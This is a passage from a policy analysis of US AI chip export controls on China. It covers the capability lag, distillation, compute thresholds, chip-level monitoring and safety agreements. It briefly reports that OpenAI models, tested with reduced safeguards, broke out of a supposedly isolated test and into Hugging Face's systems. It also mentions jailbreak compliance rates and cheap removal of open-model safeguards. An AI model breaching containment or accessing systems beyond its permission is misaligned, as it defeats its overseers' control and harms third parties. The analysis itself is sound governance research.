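That is nine months, of which 6.7 come from smaller budgets and 2.3 from higher prices.

Epoch AI's data allow a rough check on the twelvefold rate, which was only for illustration. In August 2025, OpenAI released a small open model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before the much larger GPT-5. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took 13.5 times as much training compute and scored 10.4 points higher on the ECI, so each point corresponded to about 29% more effective compute. According to scaling01, OpenAI's best score was rising by 14.3 points a year in July 2026, which implies that its effective compute was growing 36-fold a year.

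| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag from budgets | Lag from higher prices | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-fold (illustration) | 6.7 months | 2.3 months | 9.0 months |
| 14-fold (frontier's average pace since 2023) | 6.3 months | 2.1 months | 8.4 months |
| 36-fold (OpenAI's pace in July 2026) | 4.6 months | 1.6 months | 6.2 months |

The last two rows are rough, since they depend on one pair of models and on a speculative estimate for GPT-5. The total in the last row would be 4.9 months if GPT-5 took twice as much compute as estimated, and 8.5 months if it took half as much. OpenAI may also have used larger models to train the small one, which would make growth look faster than it was.

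Still, the formula's range of five to nine months is close to the measured lags. Faster growth shortens the lag in months, but the follower's disadvantage in computing power stays the same, and each month of lag represents a bigger difference in capability.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a shorter lag, of three to six months through 2028. It assumes that Beijing will pool most of the country's chips in one project with about 10% of the world's AI computing power, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. With those shares, the formula gives a lag of two to three months at twelvefold growth. Beijing had not pooled the chips by late 2026, and Chinese companies were competing with one another for them.

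### How much of the lag comes from the controls

Higher prices explain a quarter of the lag in the formula, whatever the growth rate. But this assumes the controls caused none of the difference in budgets. If Chinese companies spend less partly because they can't buy the chips they want, the controls caused some of that difference too. If they would have spent *x* times as much with chips freely on sale, the controls' part of the lag is ln(1.6*x*) / *g*.

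| Spending without the controls | Controls' part, 12-fold growth | Controls' part, 36-fold growth | Share of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 2.3 months | 1.6 months | 25% |
| 1.5 times | 4.2 months | 2.9 months | 47% |
| 2 times | 5.6 months | 3.9 months | 63% |
| 4 times (equal to American companies) | 9.0 months | 6.2 months | 100% |

*x* is probably around 1.5. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. If Chinese buyers still took 22.5% of the world's chips and Americans took three-quarters of the rest, American spending would be 2.6 times Chinese spending instead of four times, which makes *x* about 1.5.

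The estimate could reasonably be higher or lower. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, which suggests that they had money they couldn't spend on better chips. But Beijing has blocked many of the chips that Washington would allow, and the American controls didn't cause that part of the shortage. Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, testified to a House committee that limited capital and the controls both contributed to the Chinese shortage. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The four biggest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and Chinese companies seem unlikely to have matched that even without the controls.

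The 60% price penalty could also be too low for some developers. Nvidia offers about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per dollar as Huawei, so at twelvefold growth, a company that could buy only Huawei's chips would lose 4.4 months to higher prices instead of 2.3. So far, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips have helped Chinese developers avoid paying that much.

### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, could hide part of the controls' effect, because it lets a follower benefit from the leader's computing power. Leaders gain much less from it because no competitor has a stronger model for them to learn from.

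Some of the evidence comes from Chinese researchers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, drew on more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 to write training material for smaller Qwen models, and a team that included Meituan staff used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating AI agents. This practice, called distillation, is legal and also common elsewhere, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

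American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this covertly and on a much larger scale. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs, and Chan notes that OpenAI and Google have documented similar campaigns that spread requests over many accounts. Epoch AI cites an estimate that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model.

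Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique at talks in July 2026, but were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Both sides have an interest in their version. Chan, who has less at stake, called the campaigns serious but didn't think they fully explained Chinese progress, and pointed to original methods that Chinese companies have published.

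The recent American crackdown on distillation gives some indication of how much Chinese developers rely on it. Z.AI's next flagship is late, partly because of safeguards against distillation. Reuters reported that Moonshot switched to Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Developers wouldn't go to that trouble if the outputs weren't useful. They can also improve models in other ways. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times, the company says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion.

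Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold. If the saving is threefold, *R* falls from 6.4 to 2.1, and the lag falls from 9.0 months to 3.7 at twelvefold growth. But the spending gap between particular companies can be much larger than the average. Anthropic, for example, spends ten times as much as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. With a tenfold gap, the same price penalty and a threefold saving from distillation, the lag is 8.1 months. Both results are close to Epoch AI's measured range, so we can't infer from the measured lag how much distillation helps.

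Losing access to the outputs of American models would probably lengthen the lag. Without a threefold saving, the formula adds 3.7 months at 36-fold growth and 5.3 months at twelvefold growth. K3 trails by about five months on the ECI, so its total lag would be about nine or ten months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a similar figure of up to nine months, and Tao cites a CNBC report that limits on chips and distillation together could widen the gap through 2027.

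### Copied research and tuning to the tests

A follower would trail somewhat even with as many chips as the leader, because it has to learn of a new method, make it work and then train a model with it. Epoch AI suggests about three months for the training run alone. Working from limited public information, a small academic team took seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Perhaps three months of the average seven-month lag would therefore remain if the gap in computing power disappeared. In that case, computing power explains only about four months of the lag, and the controls perhaps one or two.

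Published research shortens the time a follower needs to learn a method. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with a fraction of its training compute. But the leaders copy published methods too, so open publication doesn't favour China as clearly as distillation does.

Benchmark tuning makes the true lag longer than the measured one. Developers can train a model on problems that resemble a well-known test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI warns that distilled models are especially prone to this. K3's results fit the pattern, with high scores on popular coding tests and weak ones on FrontierMath and exploit development. But its developer may instead have put its limited computing power into coding, which customers pay for. Tests whose questions developers can't see would help separate the two explanations.

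## What this means for governing AI risk through computing power

Export controls target one country, but any developer could build a dangerous AI model. Some researchers want governments to use control over computing power to monitor and, if necessary, restrict the most capable models wherever companies build them, an approach they call compute governance. The record of the chip controls is the best evidence so far on how well this might work.

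### Why chips are a lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) finds four differences between computing power and the other things a developer needs, mainly data, algorithms and talent.

- Outsiders can detect it. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power, which is how analysts could size up Huawei's Horinger campus from satellite images.
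- Its owner can withhold it. Two people can't use the same chip time, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset for almost nothing.
- Officials can count it, both in chips and in FLOP.
- Few companies make it. TSMC produces most advanced AI chips and depends on ASML's machines.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with nuclear trade. Each product under nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. The rules could also exclude ordinary computers, since data-centre AI chips were only about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022.

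Most safety law regulates how people use a product. Sastry and colleagues think this would not be enough for the most dangerous models, because a few chips can run a copy, and thieves can steal a model that its developer never released. Harm can also spread without the model, since someone who uses a model to design a pathogen can send the design anywhere.

### What each effect does for safety

Keeping China behind in AI and making AI safer are different goals. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test it believed was isolated, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes the breach to poor containment, and no restriction on China's access to chips would have prevented it.

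The goals overlap where Chinese developers take less care. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the gap in the CAISI test is large enough to take seriously.

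A delay gives defenders time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and in April 2026 fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as in an average month of 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best openly released models six to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking. At its April pace, Mozilla would fix as many bugs in six months as it would in about ten years at the 2025 rate, though the pace would surely drop as the easy bugs ran out.

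The controls account for only part of the hacking lag. If their share of it is the same as their share of the general lag, somewhere between a quarter and a half, they have added about one and a half to three months. Most organisations also can't fix flaws as quickly as Mozilla. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI already finds flaws faster than many organisations can fix them, and that the attacks seen so far mostly used old weaknesses such as default passwords. A lead makes AI safer only if the developer uses the time for safety work. Anthropic argues, plausibly, that a close race with China pushes companies to release models with less testing, but American companies would still be racing each other if China were further behind.

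A limit on the quantity of chips also reduces the number of developers who can reach the frontier, since all the chips Huawei is making in 2026 have less combined computing power than one American site, Colossus 2. Regulators or negotiators would then have fewer companies to deal with, unless Beijing pooled the chips in a secret state project.

A limit on computing power also caps the number of copies of a model that can run at once. DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could process an estimated 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro. If an AI agent working around the clock used 100 million tokens a day, mostly by rereading its own history, those chips would support 31,000 to 48,000 agents. Colossus 2 could run a few million. The cap matters for dangers that grow with the number of agents, such as AI systems that speed up AI research or attack thousands of networks at a time, but much less for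 a single attack.

A cost penalty does very little to stop one determined developer or attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65 with the best public model, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Chips that doubled the price would raise that to about £130, which would not deter a government or a criminal gang. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* also argues that the cost of any fixed capability falls fast. If it falls fourfold a year, the decline offsets a twofold penalty in six months.

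### Openly released models

A delay stops helping once a developer publishes a model's parameters, because nobody can take them back. In the joint British and American tests, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in from start to finish in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Users can also remove safeguards from open models. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who did this to Meta's Llama 2 with one GPU and $200.

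Chip controls can't do much about the use of such a model. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes when stored in 4-bit numbers. That fits in one server with eight B300s, or $320,000 worth of chips at the price used earlier. The November 2026 rule on rented computing applies only once a customer rents a little over 200 B300s, enough for about 25 such servers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing how people run models, such as monitoring queries and checking who the customers are. Most can already be done with working commercial technology, but they depend on a company that runs the model for its customers, and with an open model there may be no such company.

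The controls could still affect when a dangerous capability becomes public. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models, so slowing them down also delays when criminals everywhere get the capability. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, suspect the opposite effect, that denying China chips led it to build cheaper, open AI technology and give it away. They point out that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

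That figure measures how popular the models are, not why their developers publish them. A trailing company has commercial reasons to give its model away, with or without export controls. Anthropic also says Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models private, though K3 is a large exception.

Restricting open models would have downsides too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny its two strongest models to all foreigners. The company couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models worldwide, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend open models as one of several hedges for countries that can't train their own. So far there is little sign of widespread harm to individuals. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had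 suffered a cyber incident between June and September 2026. But three months is a short time, and the polls would miss most attacks on companies.

### Thresholds on training compute

Several governments have used FLOP to decide which models deserve scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

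The American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have missed the strongest Chinese models of 2026. By the rule of thumb, Kimi K3 used perhaps 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, less than a quarter of that threshold, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, just under even the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. The rule is too rough to settle whether V4-Pro exceeded the European threshold, so a regulator would need DeepSeek's own records.

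Sparse designs explain much of this, since K3 uses only about one in 27 of its parameters for each token. Training a dense model of the same size on the same number of tokens would have taken about 5.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That model would probably be better than K3, but K3 is far better than a dense model trained with the same FLOP as K3. Moonshot reports that the sparser design, along with better training methods and data, made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

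Such gains compound over several years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, V4-Pro's training run was equivalent to one of about 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2023, when the executive order came out.

Much capability also comes after pre-training. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. A rule that counts only pre-training would treat K3 and the further-trained K3.1 Pro as equally risky. Using more inference also increases capability, but none of the thresholds counts it. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup>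 if it can try many times or reason for longer.

The main defence of thresholds is Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). It proposes using FLOP as an initial filter to pick out the models regulators should examine, not as a measure of risk. Tests of what a model can do would then determine which safeguards it needs. A developer can estimate FLOP before training starts, a cloud company can check the number without seeing the code, and small firms are exempt automatically. Capability tests track risk better, but they can't be run until a model exists, and by then someone could already have stolen it. Critics object that developers will find ways to stay under the threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that using less compute generally makes a model less capable.

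Part of their advice is out of date. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. They also noted that improvements after pre-training could help a model as much as using five to 20 times the training compute. The EU's approach, which also counts the compute used for post-training and for generating training data, has held up better.

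Moving the compute threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Sparse models are a reason to lower it, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, which is a lot for a regulator to examine closely. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Heim and Koessler expected pressure both to raise and to lower the threshold, and want regulators to update it regularly.

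A training-compute threshold is still a reasonable first filter for American companies, whose largest runs are well above it. It works less well for Chinese companies, partly because of the export controls. A developer short of chips has a strong incentive to use sparse designs, distillation and post-training, all of which keep its FLOP total low. An international rule based on training compute would therefore miss more Chinese models than American ones of the same ability.

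### A second supply chain

Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that export controls could undermine compute governance. By pushing China to make its own chips, the controls could in time produce "a wholly separate supply chain" without American companies in it. The US government can require Nvidia to build tracking into its chips or to refuse sales to a reckless developer, but it has no such power over Huawei. Chinese-made chips already provided about a third of China's computing power at the start of 2026.

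Smuggling has a similar effect sooner. Smuggled chips have no reliable sales records, so a future inspector would not know where to look. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, which could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under six days if someone gathered them in one place. But they are scattered among many owners, which makes such a run unlikely and an inspection harder.

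Anthropic answers that China would have built its own industry anyway. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and national chip fund years before the controls began. Chip controls affect China's demand for domestic chips, while controls on chipmaking tools affect how many it can produce. Like IFP, Anthropic would tighten the controls on older DUV machines and on the servicing of machines already in China. It cites a forecast that Huawei's output of computing power will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

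Those percentages are useful if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but the absolute number of chips matters more for monitoring all dangerous training. At the 19% utilisation that Meituan achieved, the chips Huawei is making in 2026 could together complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a week. Barnett argues more generally that enough untracked chips could defeat a limit on training, even if inspectors could see most of the world's stock.

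Tighter controls on chipmaking tools would still help, because they keep the second supply chain small and concentrated in a few factories. Barnett thinks it is much easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find chips already sold. Inspectors would mainly need to visit the factories of SMIC and CXMT, if Beijing ever agreed to let them in.

Selling more chips wouldn't have preserved American oversight by itself. The H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold to China came without any means of monitoring their use, and Beijing has since turned away most of the H200s it could have bought. The erosion argument therefore supports attaching conditions to sales more than it supports selling freely.

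### Chips that report or limit their own use

The condition closest to becoming law is a location check. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that Congress is considering for the annual defence bill, would require companies to verify that exported AI chips haven't been diverted. One method is to send the chip a signal from a server in a known place and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within four milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 km away. If a chip registered in southern Malaysia were in Shenzhen, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds.

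The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about the conversation.

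*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) finds the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 weak. The Commerce Department could choose on-site audits instead of location signals, and the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the audit date can move chips back before the inspectors arrive, which is why nuclear inspections rely on surprise. The requirement could also take up to a year to start after the bill becomes law. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's wording on these points is clear enough.

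Location checks show where a chip is, but not what it computes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, four of which are in the table.

| Mechanism | What it would reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Software that recognises training from power and network use | Large training runs | Usable now with honest customers (95% accurate in tests); not tested against deliberate disguise |
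| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large order | A few years at most |
| Counters built into the chip | How many operations it has done | Needs research and development |

The most ambitious option is a counter built into the chip. In one design, thousands of small security circuits each hold an allowance of operations, which shrinks as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it gets a new licence. With 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, the design would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors. Nvidia's chips already count operations, but those counters are meant for finding bugs, and an owner who controls the chip's built-in software could probably tamper with them.

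*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", considers how rival countries could trust a device that puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor. The second processor would check the chip's work and could prove to outsiders that the chip had followed agreed rules. If the United States and China didn't trust each other's engineering, each could supply its own checking processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Aarne and Petrie think using two checking processors might raise the extra cost from about 5% to 10%.

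Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examine one in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of *n* doctored chips is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 63% for 1,000 doctored chips and 95% for 3,000, so a country could hardly hide enough of them for a large training run. But someone trying to steal a model may need only one doctored chip, which the sample would almost never include.

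Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least ready. One estimate in the survey gives 18 months to four years for chip companies to develop built-in counters, and another four years until enough chips have them. If work started at the end of 2026, enough chips would have counters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects a few companies' dominance of chipmaking to end on a similar timescale. The system also works only if Huawei's chips have the same counters, which neither Nvidia nor Washington can arrange.

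### Agreements with China

Anthropic thinks the prospects for safety talks with China are best when the United States has a large lead. It estimates that closing the gaps in the controls and stopping distillation could secure a 12-to-24-month lead, which would give Washington influence over Chinese safety practices and relieve the pressure on American companies to cut corners.

Graylin, a Stanford fellow, and Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence official, think denying China advanced chips defeats its own purpose. They say the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed during years of restrictions, and that other countries learn from sudden bans not to depend on American technology. They also argue that China regulates AI development. Developers must pass a security assessment before releasing a model to the public, and more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the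 end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser take Beijing's refusal of the H200 chip as a sign that it isn't pursuing the most powerful AI above all else. They want the two countries to cooperate where they share an interest.

Their essay is mostly about controls on models, and they don't show that chip controls have blocked any safety agreement. The narrowing gap is also weak evidence, since Chinese developers had smuggled and rented chips during those years. Beijing's refusal of the H200 is equally consistent with a long race in which it wants its own chip industry first. Their point about the filing system is stronger, because a government that already reviews models before release has some of what an agreement would need, even if much of the review concerns political content.

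Events in 2026 don't support the stronger claim that controls and agreements exclude each other. In September, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, with a dialogue on AI to follow in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). On 19 November, the day the rule on rented computing took effect, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions that involve AI, though neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

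These promises are easy to make because neither side has to open a data centre or give up a model. They also came when the American lead was several months, not the 12 to 24 months Anthropic has in mind, so they don't test its claim. A large lead might even make Washington less willing to accept a serious agreement. For example, a shared cap on training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would restrict American developers immediately and Chinese developers only later, so China would have more to gain from it.

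Belfield proposes that countries be allowed to import advanced chips only if they let an international agency check their AI developers, much as countries accept inspections under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in return for access to civilian technology. Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips badly enough for this offer to have some appeal. But Beijing's import restrictions suggest that the government wants them less, and the offer will lose value as Huawei's output grows.

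Any agreement in the next few years would have to work without built-in counters. Inspectors could use satellite images, electricity records and visits to chip factories and data centres. These methods would probably be enough to find a cluster the size of Horinger, but not a few servers running an open model. For governments that don't trust the monitoring, Barnett adds a last resort of switching the chips off and letting the other side's inspectors confirm it. That would end the ordinary use of those chips, so few governments would accept it unless they were already very frightened.
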